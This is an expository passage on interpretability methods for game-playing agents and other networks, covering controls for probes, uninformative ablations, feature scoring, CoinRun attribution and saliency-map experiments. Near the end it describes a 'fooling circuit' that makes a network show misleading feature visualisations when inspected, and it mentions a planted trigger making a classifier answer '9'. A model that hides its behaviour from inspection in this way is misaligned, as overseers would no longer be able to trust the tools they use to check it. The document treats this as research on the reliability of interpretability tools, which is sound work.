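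A useful control is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained apparently meaningful brain activity from the standard analysis of the time. In the paper's own example, a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a language model with random weights. An untrained Bimpala would probably pass the cheese test too, since random filters rarely give the same output for yellow and the colour of the maze floor. Only the difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores could be attributed to training.

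The fixed position also makes the probe's result ambiguous, as happens when the cheese is always in one corner of the training mazes. The probe may detect cheese, or anything unusual at (8, 14), and mazes with a different object at that position would help to tell which. Lee and colleagues give a similar example from translation. If all doctors in the training set were men and all men were doctors, a neuron that activates on "doctor" might represent the profession or the gender.

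The singular value decomposition separates the spatial pattern *m*₁, which is specific to the chosen position, from the channel direction *u*₁, which applies at any position because a convolution uses the same filters everywhere. A researcher can therefore compute the map for *u*₁ on a maze with the cheese in any corner and check whether the bright spot moves to that corner. This would test the response claim in the sense of "tracks", which the probe's score does not settle.

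### How much of the probe the top direction captures

The largest component of the probe accounted for about 30% of the variance in its weights, and it took 16 components to reach 90%. The share of component *i* is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. If the probe had used only one combination of channels with one spatial pattern, a single component would have accounted for all of the variance. The eigenfilters computed for *u*₁ therefore explain a signal that makes up less than a third of the probe by this measure.

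A low share need not mean that the network represents cheese in a complicated way. Suppose the piece of cheese straddles two neighbouring positions, and that channel 1 detects its left edge and channel 2 its right edge. The ideal probe then puts weight 1 on channel 1 at the left position and weight 1 on channel 2 at the right position:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its singular values are both 1, so no single component can account for more than half of it, even though the rule is simple. Training can also spread out the probe's weights. Many different sets of weights solve a task this easy almost perfectly, and some of the weights in any set may be due to chance in the sample.

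A component with 30% of the probe's squared weights could account for nearly all of the probe's success, because its contribution to the score depends on the activations it multiplies as well as on its size. Similarly, an eigenvalue alone doesn't determine how much a pattern contributes during play. Running the probe with only its first component and counting the mazes it still classifies correctly would measure that component's contribution directly.

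### An ablation that could not have failed

Oozeer and colleagues also tested how many eigenfilters the agent needs in order to play. They decomposed each output channel separately, without using the cheese direction, kept its *k* largest eigenfilters, and deleted the rest. They then ran the agent in 20 environments with fixed random seeds. In the last convolutional layer, deleting eigenfilters made the agent take more steps to solve the maze, and keeping the top two per channel was enough to restore its performance. They ran a similar ablation on all convolutional layers at once.

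Keeping two eigenfilters per channel leaves the layer's output the same for every possible input, apart from rounding errors. A single bilinear channel has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, whatever its weights are, so the deleted terms are all multiplied by zero. The resemblance to the result for handwritten digits, where a few patterns accounted for nearly all of the network's performance, is therefore superficial. Truncating all layers together also changes nothing, because each layer passes unchanged activations to the next, up to the action probabilities. Given the same random draws, the agent must make exactly the same moves.

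An agent with random weights would also pass this test, because it would navigate mazes about as badly with two eigenfilters per channel as with its full weights. The recovery at *k* = 2 is useful for checking the decomposition code for bugs, but it is not evidence that training produced a simple structure.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, suggest a question that exposes tests of this kind. If the proposed mechanism were absent, how likely would the method be to reveal its absence? They call a test *severe* if it would probably prove a false proposal wrong. The rule for updating odds expresses the same idea. If *H* is the hypothesis that each channel relies on a few meaningful patterns, then after the agent passes,

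$$\frac{P(H\mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not }H\mid \text{pass})}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid H)}{P(\text{pass}\mid \text{not }H)} .$$

The agent passes with probability 1 whether or not *H* is true, so the last fraction is 1 and the experiment should not change how strongly a reader believes *H*. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complain that researchers often fail to state concrete null and alternative outcomes. Trying to state a null outcome for this ablation would have shown that none existed.

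Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) ran a similar experiment that could have failed, in *Weight-based Decomposition*. They decomposed the score for each digit, which combines many channels, into 300 eigenvectors. Keeping only the top 10 per digit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The algebra did not rule out a large drop, so the small drop was informative about what training had produced.

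### Keeping fewer than two eigenfilters

Below *k* = 2, the maze ablation changes the network, and its outcome was not determined in advance. The text uses the label *k* = 1 for two ablation conditions, so a precise statement about either might be wrong. The broader finding is that the top positive and top negative eigenfilters have to work together. Oozeer and colleagues say the experiment shows nothing more detailed than that.

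The channel whose output is *x*₁*x*₂ shows why the positive and negative eigenfilters have to work together. Its positive term is (*x*₁ + *x*₂)²/4 and its negative term is −(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²/4. On the input (3, 0), the terms are 2.25 and −2.25, which cancel to give the correct output of 0. With only the positive eigenfilter left, the channel outputs 2.25 instead, and it can never output a negative number. Much of what any product computes depends on this cancellation, even when the product is unrelated to cheese.

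Deleting one of the two should therefore usually do damage, even in a network that computes something meaningless. It would do no damage if the deleted pattern never occurred in play, so the observed damage rules out that one eigenfilter of every channel was idle in these mazes. The damage doesn't show what any of the eigenfilters detects.

### An agent that can do without the layer

The agent still solved mazes with the last convolution removed altogether, so reaching the cheese is a weak test for every other ablation of that layer. If an agent that keeps two of the layer's eigenfilters per channel reaches the cheese, that is little evidence that those two are responsible, since an agent with none of them also reaches it.

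The number of steps is a finer measure. Let *Tₖ* be the average number of steps with *k* eigenfilters per channel, and *T* the average for the intact agent. The share of the damage that *k* eigenfilters repair is

$$R_k=\frac{T_0-T_k}{T_0-T}.$$

For *k* = 2 this ratio is 1 by algebra. For *k* = 1 it is informative only if the denominator is clearly larger than the differences that chance produces between runs. Chance can have a large effect with only 20 environments. Even if an ablated agent solved all 20, the data would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 14% on mazes of the same kind.

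An agent may keep working without one of its layers either because the layer does little that matters in these mazes or because other parts of the network can do the same thing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the second case *overdetermination*, meaning that several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. This is plausible in an IMPALA network because the architecture normally includes connections that carry activations past a layer and add them back in afterwards. Removing only the layer can't separate the two explanations. A researcher would also have to remove the suspected alternative route, both alone and together with the layer.

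Solving a maze is also weak evidence that an agent detects cheese. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) studied another maze agent and found that it consistently moved towards the top right corner even without an explicit goal there. An agent with this habit will reach any cheese on its route. Testing whether a cheese eigenfilter affects the agent's choices would require looking at junctions where the cheese is down one branch and the agent's habits favour the other.

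### One eigenvector per action

Oozeer and colleagues decomposed the weights towards each action, such as moving left, and found that the agent could perform with a single eigenvector per action. This result is more informative because the agent could easily have needed dozens. An action's score combines many bilinear outputs, so its interaction matrix can have many large eigenvalues.

With only one term left, the part of an action's score that comes from this layer is

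$$\lambda\,(e\cdot x)^2,$$

where *x* is the layer's input. The agent then chooses its move by comparing how well its current activations match one pattern per action. This is a real simplification of the last stage of the policy. It is a finding about behaviour in the mazes tested, and it is subject to the same leniency as the other ablations, since an agent that can lose a whole convolution may also tolerate a crude approximation of its action scores. It would be stronger if the shortened agent made the same move as the intact one in nearly every frame, which is a more demanding standard than reaching the cheese.

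The result also doesn't establish what the patterns mean. The vector *x* consists of activations from deep in the network rather than pixels, so an eigenvector for "left" can't be displayed as a picture of a maze where left is the correct move. Interpreting it requires tracing it back through the earlier layers or observing which mazes produce activations that match it.

### Why the eigenfilters were hard to read

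Oozeer and colleagues report that they had great difficulty interpreting the units of computation without data. They also tried the standard remedy of collecting the observations that activate an eigenvector most strongly and looking for what they have in common, but these examples tended to be uninformative.

They do not settle why, but the algebra suggests two reasons. One is that *e* · *x* is squared, so a pattern and its negative activate an eigenvector equally. A list of the eigenvector's strongest activations may therefore mix two opposite kinds of frame, with no single theme common to both. Sorting the examples by the sign of *e* · *x* before squaring would separate them.

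The other reason is that eigenvectors can cancel each other's effects. In the digit networks of Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, the three images that most activated the leading positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. Judged by those images alone, the eigenvector detected 4s and raised the score for 1, which makes no sense. But the leading negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, and they expect it to cancel most of the mistaken activation. Neither eigenvector can be understood from its own examples, and the same may be true of the pairs in the maze agent.

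Starting from a concept did help. Oozeer and colleagues used the decomposition to break the cheese probe into smaller units, which they could compare on mazes with and without cheese. If the two mazes in a pair are otherwise identical, any difference in an eigenfilter's activation must be due to the cheese. This is causal evidence about the eigenfilter's input, but it doesn't show whether the eigenfilter's output makes the mouse turn towards the cheese.

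### Later work on bilinear networks

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) defines *tensor similarity*, a measure of how closely the functions computed by two networks agree. It is calculated from the weights alone, so it can be used to recognise some uninformative ablations before running them. It applies to bilinear networks and others built from products. The similarity is 1 if and only if one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's for every input.

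For two bilinear outputs with interaction matrices *A* and *B*, it amounts to comparing their outputs on random static, in which every input number is an independent draw from a normal distribution:

$$\langle A,B\rangle=\mathbb{E}\big[(x^TAx)(x^TBx)\big]=\operatorname{tr}A\,\operatorname{tr}B+2\operatorname{tr}(AB),\qquad \text{sim}=\frac{\langle A,B\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle A,A\rangle\langle B,B\rangle}} .$$

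Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the channel *x*₁*x*₂, keeping both eigenfilters gives a similarity of 1, so no maze or other input could reveal a difference. Keeping only the positive eigenfilter gives ½ ÷ √¾, or about 0.58.

Values below 1 are harder to apply to an agent. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal in every frame, the single eigenfilter reproduces the channel perfectly during play, despite its similarity of 0.58. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues regard independence from data as an advantage, and for their purposes it is. In one experiment, they trained a classifier of house numbers to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the image. Tensor similarity detected the change, but comparisons on clean images missed it. Their other experiments involve modular arithmetic and language, not games. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) also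 derives geometric structure from weights alone, and names causal ablation of that structure as the most fruitful next step.

*how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a LessWrong post that builds on the work of Mini and colleagues, studies a maze agent that collects several objects. Its main clue came from tracking the average activation across all channels during a rollout. Regions of interest had strongly negative activations, which moved towards zero as the agent collected the objects.

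## What a feature responds to in frames from the game

Oozeer and colleagues learned little from the frames that most strongly activated their eigenvectors. For other features, these frames often share an obvious theme, and researchers usually name a feature by listing them. A researcher who finds a coin in each of a channel's twenty strongest frames will probably call it a coin channel. The list supports that name, but it doesn't test most of the claim that the channel responds to coins.

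A feature responds to a thing if it is active when the thing is present and quiet when the thing is absent. To test a claim that a feature responds to something, a researcher has to decide how large an activation counts as active, whether the thing must be at the feature's own position or can be anywhere in the frame, and which frames the claim covers. Here, the claim covers the frames the agent receives while playing.

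### Counting frames

In a hypothetical example, a researcher draws 10,000 random frames from an agent's rollouts, finds a coin in 200 of them, and records whether each of two channels is active.

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Active, coin present | 180 | 40 |
| Active, no coin | 420 | 0 |
| Quiet, coin present | 20 | 160 |
| Quiet, no coin | 9,380 | 9,800 |
| Precision | 0.30 | 1.00 |
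| Recall | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.60 |

*Precision* is the share of active frames that contain a coin, and *recall* is the share of coin frames in which the channel is active. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The twenty strongest frames for each channel could all contain coins. Channel A's 420 false alarms may be weaker than its strongest responses to coins. Channel B misses 160 coins, perhaps because it responds only to coins on a light background, and a list of frames in which the channel is active cannot include those misses. The strongest examples therefore test precision at the highest activations but do not test recall.

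*AUC* is the probability that a random frame with a coin activates the channel more than a random frame without one, counting ties as half. It doesn't require a threshold. If a channel has only two levels, active and quiet, AUC is the average of its recall and the share of coinless frames in which it is quiet. For channel A that is (0.90 + 0.957) ÷ 2, or 0.93, which is high even though seven in ten of the channel's activations are false alarms. Because coins are rare, the channel is correctly quiet in thousands of coinless frames, so its 420 false alarms lower the AUC only slightly.

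Precision also depends on how common the thing is. If *r* is the recall, *f* the share of coinless frames that activate the channel, and *p* the share of frames with a coin, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,p}{r\,p+f\,(1-p)} .$$

Channel A responds to 90% of frames with a coin (r = 0.90) and 4.3% of frames without one (f = 0.043). Its precision is 0.30 when 2% of frames contain coins, but would be 0.95 on a test set where half of them do. Scores from balanced test sets can therefore make a feature look far more reliable than it is during play.

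In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 ways of scoring a label against a unit's activations. They took correct labels, either deleted half of the positive ones or added as many random ones, and checked whether the score fell. When they added labels, scores based only on the most active inputs never fell. AUC failed one of the two tests whichever way round they computed it, mainly because of rare concepts. F1 and ordinary correlation passed both. But correlation failed when half of the sample came from the strongest activations, a common shortcut.

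Research on language models has also measured how often a well-labelled feature fails to activate on text that fits its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected texts that activated a feature, had a language model write similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poorly written texts don't explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples. Most of the features were active on more than half of the new texts, but the examples used to label them could not have shown which ones would not be.

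Papers on game-playing agents evaluate features in different ways. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used F1 scores to compare single channels with features from sparse autoencoders. The channels matched or beat the autoencoder features, with an average lead of 5.9% for features that represent the agent's actions. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that chooses shapes and buckets according to a rule. It sets a minimum precision for features, then measures how many of the relevant decisions those features cover. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues label features of a chess network based on the positions that activate them most strongly. Many of the labels are tactical motifs such as forks and pins. Some other features were hard to interpret from the positions alone but became clear once the researchers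 identified the square where each activation occurred. They call these results preliminary.

### Optimised images and frames from play in CoinRun

In 2020, researchers trained a convolutional network on the original version of CoinRun, which draws the player's velocity as two grey squares in the top left corner of the image. After about two billion training steps, the network failed about one level in 200. The researchers wanted to know which objects it detected, so they tried two ways of finding out what each channel responds to.

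*Feature visualisation* starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a channel's activation. On image classifiers it often produces recognisable textures and parts of objects, but on the CoinRun network it produced featureless clouds of colour for every layer except the first. The researchers tried shifting the image between steps, penalising extreme colours, changing the target of the optimisation, and retraining the agent with randomly generated artwork and with added noise. None of this noticeably improved the images.

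"Understanding RL Vision" suggests that CoinRun may not require much vision. A network can recognise a buzzsaw from a small configuration of pixels. This shortcut works on the narrow range of images in the game, but feature visualisation searches far outside that range, where the same shortcut can respond to almost anything.

The other method used *dataset examples*, which are real observations that strongly activate a feature. The researchers sampled a few thousand frames from play and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the activations. This approximates the activations as sums of a few patterns, without negative numbers. Most of the patterns were close to single channels. For each pattern, the researchers displayed the patches of game image that activated it most.

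From these patches, the researchers could label features in the third of the five convolutional layers as a coin, a step or the left edge of a box. Some of the 16 labels contained an "or", such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and one ended in a question mark.

A *spatially aware* version of the method can reveal responses that the ordinary lists miss. For each position in the grid, it finds the frame with the strongest activation there and assembles the patches into one picture laid out like the screen. For the coin feature, the left half of the picture was mostly blank because coins never appear there. But in the top left corner, the feature responded strongly to a white velocity square, which means that the agent is moving right at full speed. The claim "this feature is active only when there is a coin" is therefore false for whole frames, though it could still be true for the rest of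 the screen. A feature can play both roles in CoinRun because the velocity squares are always in the same place, so later layers can use an activation's position to distinguish a velocity square from a coin.

### Attribution to the value estimate

*Attribution* divides one of the network's outputs among the activations that contributed to it. The CoinRun researchers applied it mainly to the value estimate, which in this game is roughly the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for delay. If *a* is the list of activations in a layer and *F* computes the value from them, the attribution to activation *i* is

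$$a_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\,d\alpha .$$

The method increases all activations together from zero to their actual levels and adds up how much each one raises the output along the way. The attributions sum exactly to F(a) − F(0). For example, if F = a₁a₂ and both activations equal 1, each receives ½, for the correct total of 1. Multiplying each activation by its gradient at the end point would give each 1 and count the output twice.

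The researchers then factorised the attributions instead of the activations. This picked out features that matter for the value estimate, including coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. The researchers displayed these features in different colours over each frame of a rollout. In one example, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution.

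The display helped explain errors. The researchers searched rollouts for steps that turned out unusually well or badly compared with the value estimate, and found two cases in which the network had "hallucinated" an object. In one, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature, and the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. In the other, the agent itself, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature, and the estimate dropped from 94% to 85%. Lists of a feature's strongest examples tend to omit false alarms like these. Both were too brief to affect what the agent did.

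Attributions can also have a surprising sign. The buzzsaw feature sometimes received positive and negative attributions at neighbouring positions in the same frame. The researchers' best guess is that when things occur together in the game, the network can use them in several equivalent ways. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should add 2% to the value estimate, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both methods give the same estimates in every ordinary level, but a network using the second would seem to treat walls as a bad sign.

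### The diversity hypothesis

The interpretable features disappeared when the researchers trained an agent on only 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if it had memorised how many steps were left, and its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background. This result led the researchers to propose the *diversity hypothesis*, that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training environment is varied enough at the same level of abstraction as the features. CoinRun varies the layout of objects but has only a few visual patterns and simple rules of movement, and the interpretable features were only in the layer that locates objects.

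To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two of the researchers then judged whether each feature responded consistently to the same objects and had a sensible effect on the value estimate. The table gives averages over the two agents, and the last column also averages over the two judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
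|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The trend is clear from 1,000 levels upwards, but the averages hide large disagreements between the two judges. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges didn't see the number of levels, though they could partly guess it from how smooth the value estimate was. They stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. The researchers therefore described the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven". They also acknowledged that if the optimised images were hard to read for lack of visual variety, randomising the artwork should have made them more readable, and it didn't.

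### Testing the labels by editing the network

The scores for interpretability depend on people's impressions. The researchers also tested two labels by predicting what would kill the agent if it lost the corresponding feature. If *v* is the feature's direction across channels, the matrix

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{T}}{|v|^2}$$

removes the component along *v* from any list of activations and leaves the rest. They multiplied the next layer's weights by this matrix, so that the layer could no longer receive the feature. Because the directions were close to single channels, this was almost the same as disconnecting one channel. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded which object caused each failure.

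| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent run into buzzsaws about 34 times as often, as expected from its label, while the agent's other failures hardly changed. An edit that merely damaged the network would have increased failures of every kind. If the feature had detected hazards in general, collisions with enemies would have become more common too.

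The last row of the table gives an idea of how much the label leaves out. With buzzsaws invisible, the original agent had no way to see them and failed on 32.20% of levels because of them. Removing the feature produced

$$\frac{12.76-0.37}{32.20-0.37}\approx 39\%$$

of that increase. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Repeating the edit on further features raised the figure to at most about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The 39% is a share of the extra failures, and does not mean that the feature holds 39% of the network's information about buzzsaws, since an agent with a fainter signal may still jump in time.

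The enemy edit was slightly less specific. Failures caused by left-moving enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%, but those caused by right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can turn round, so an enemy that was moving left when the agent failed to react may have been moving right when they collided. Alternatively, the feature may respond weakly to enemies moving right. Counting its activations in frames with left-moving enemies and in frames with right-moving ones would help to decide between the two explanations.

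### Saliency maps tested by altering the game

A *saliency map* is a heat map laid over a game frame to show which pixels most affect the network's output. Some methods compute it from gradients, and others blur or mask part of the frame and measure how the output changes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used these maps to explain game-playing agents and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

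Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations on agents for the Atari games Breakout and Amidar. They used versions of the games that let them change the positions of objects or the score directly, so the game itself drew the altered frame. Blurring part of a frame creates an image that the game would never show.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. The saliency map was bright around such a gap, but the brightness depended heavily on where on the screen the gap was. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored them, the brightness changed and in some cases faded. The original map fits a popular belief that agents learn to aim at the gap, but if that explained the brightness, the bright area should have moved with the gap.

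In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Resetting and randomising it made the agent play worse, so the agent's moves depended on the score. But the maps looked nearly the same in all four conditions. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27), and only one of the correlations was statistically significant. The maps correctly showed that the score could matter, but not which changes to it would harm the agent's play.

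Measurements did not confirm the third explanation, that the agent avoids enemies by noticing the ones close to it. This explanation came from watching the maps, where nearby enemies seemed brighter. In 1,000 frames of play, the correlation between distance and brightness ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, every correlation was within 0.07 of zero.

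Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but need experiments to confirm them. Researchers still use the maps widely, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works on them. Some later studies include such experiments. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency over each object and compared agents trained with four algorithms. In Breakout, DQN and QR-DQN agents had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. Changing the colour of the bricks ruined the play of the DQN and QR-DQN agents but barely affected the others. Changing the colour of the score and the wall affected none of the agents.

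Beylier and colleagues also found that, in a version of Pong with two balls, agents most often went for the ball with more saliency, even after the balls had swapped colours. So the total saliency on each object can predict behaviour in some games. However, the Breakout result is based on only four algorithms, and other differences between them might explain why two were fragile.

None of these experiments can show whether a map correctly describes the computation inside the network, because nobody has an independent description to compare it with. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) address this by rebuilding the Atari console as a differentiable program. It reproduces the memory and screen of a reference emulator exactly on 64 games. Since every step of the console's operation is known, researchers can apply saliency methods to it and check the results. So far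 Maier and colleagues have shown this on the path from the joystick to the screen, and a method that works on a console could still fail on a trained network.

### A neuron with a different meaning in each dataset

A clear theme in real examples can mislead, because it may come from the collection the examples were drawn from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model. For neuron 221, these sentences had a different theme in each of three collections, and any one of the collections would have supported a confident label. The top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or a case.

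Bolukbasi and colleagues examined neurons in BERT over four collections of text and found an average of 2.5 distinct themes per neuron. Annotators agreed that there was a theme in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in the space of activations, and 14% of lists of ten sentences chosen at random. A clear theme is therefore not evidence that a neuron has a special role. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the effect partly by the way BERT places similar sentences close together, so that the furthest sentences in almost any direction resemble one another. The theme changes between collections because each occupies its own region of the space. They recommend testing labels on several datasets.

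For a game-playing agent, frames from differently generated levels can serve as the other datasets. Random combinations of channels would be a useful control. If the frames that activate these combinations most strongly were as easy to label as those for the CoinRun features, the readable patches would be little evidence about those particular features, though the buzzsaw edit would still support the buzzsaw label.

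Later work traced part of the illusion to labels that are too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored highly on a common automated test because the test relies heavily on examples in which the feature is active. According to the same paper, the problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) avoids this problem by using separate sentences to test whether a neuron activates on what the label describes and whether it activates only on that.

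### Deceived feature visualisations

The clouds of colour from the CoinRun network were at least obviously uninformative. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built image classifiers whose feature visualisations look convincing and are wrong. Their *fooling circuit* replaces a unit *F*, which responds to feathers, with a unit *A* that also receives the output of a doughnut unit *D*. A small classifier *E* outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for images made by optimisation. In simplified form, with a very large constant *k*,

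$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big).$$

On a photograph, E is 1, so the doughnut term is zero and A equals F. During feature visualisation, E is 0 and A equals D, so the visualisation shows a doughnut, even though in photographs the unit responds only to feathers. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another technique, they made all 512 units of a layer in a different network produce nearly the same visualisation, without changing its accuracy.

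Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem in an ordinary network, which nobody had tampered with to install such a circuit. They compared the activations caused by photographs of a class with those caused by a visualisation of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisation's activations were about as different from those of the photographs as the activations of photographs from unrelated classes were, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The network produced the same output for both but processed them largely differently, so studying the visualisation reveals little about how the network processes photographs.

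They also proved that the inputs with the highest and lowest activations can't, in general, determine how a unit responds to other inputs. For example, between 0 and 1, the functions x and x²⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at 0 and their maximum of 1 at 1. But at 0.9, the first is 0.9 and the second is about 0.12. Someone who knew only the extremes couldn't tell whether the value at 0.9 was closer to the maximum or the minimum. The theorems cover neural networks in general, and a guarantee is possible only with strong additional knowledge about the function.

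Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it, and always combining it with real examples. They add that even this combination may be unreliable, because other researchers have shown that someone with access to a network can manipulate which natural images activate a unit most.

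## Information that can be decoded and information the agent uses

Researchers often don't know which channel holds a piece of information, or whether many channels share it. A linear probe can search all of them at once. Its score for answer *k* is

$$s_k = w_k\cdot g + b_k,$$

where *g* is the list of activations. Training the probe sets *wₖ* and *bₖ* and leaves the network itself unchanged. The researcher then counts how often the highest-scoring answer is right on new observations.

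A high probe score has three possible explanations. The network may have computed the property. The property may have been just as easy to decode from the observation as from the activations. Or the probe may have learned to compute the property from other information in the activations.

It is not obvious what "computed" means here, because a network can't add information about its input. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) points out that a layer can only preserve or lose information, but it can make the information easier to extract. Suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1, and the property is whether they are equal. The inputs determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them gives the right answer for all four combinations. If a layer outputs the product of the inputs, a linear probe can read the answer from that one number.

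### Controls for a probe

A researcher can train the same kind of probe on the raw observation to test whether the property was already easy to decode from the input. Oozeer and colleagues' cheese probe lacked this control. Training the probe on the activations of an untrained network is a stricter comparison, because even random layers combine their inputs in new ways and give the probe more numbers to work with.

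The usual way to check whether a probe is learning the task itself is to train it on random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed a language model called ELMo for parts of speech. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe was right on 97.2% of words in the real task and 71.2% in the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because this larger probe did almost as well on random labels, its high score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. A probe with 10 hidden units also scored 97.2% on the real task, but only 80.6% on the control task.

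Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control task on a network with random weights and found much lower control scores, so control scores, and therefore selectivity, depend on the activations as well as the probe's capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language because it always gives a word such as "love" the same label, whereas in English "love" can be a noun or a verb.

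Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines such comparisons into a scale. The *floor* is the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, and the *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

$$U=\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}} .$$

If *U* is zero or negative, the simple inputs can account for the probe's score. The result depends on which inputs the researcher counts as simple, so Garg recommends choosing them before looking at the probe's score.

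### Plans decoded from a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues used probes to find out whether a Sokoban agent plans its moves. The agent is *model-free*, meaning nobody gave it a simulator of the game to plan with. Its network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 channels on an 8×8 grid that matches the board. The network makes three passes, called *ticks*, through these layers before each move.

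The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of two concepts, each of which assigns one of five labels (up, down, left, right or never) to every square:

- *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Both concepts describe the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers could label them only after the agent had finished a level. They trained the probes on 3,000 runs and tested them on 1,000 others. A 1×1 probe receives only the 32 activations at the square it classifies and has 160 weights. A 3×3 probe also receives the activations at the neighbouring squares and has 1,440 weights. Probes this small are unlikely to compute a route through a level by themselves.

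Most squares have the label "never", so accuracy would be misleading. If 80% of squares had that label, a probe that always predicted "never" would be 80% accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five labels. The same probe would have a macro F1 of only 0.18.

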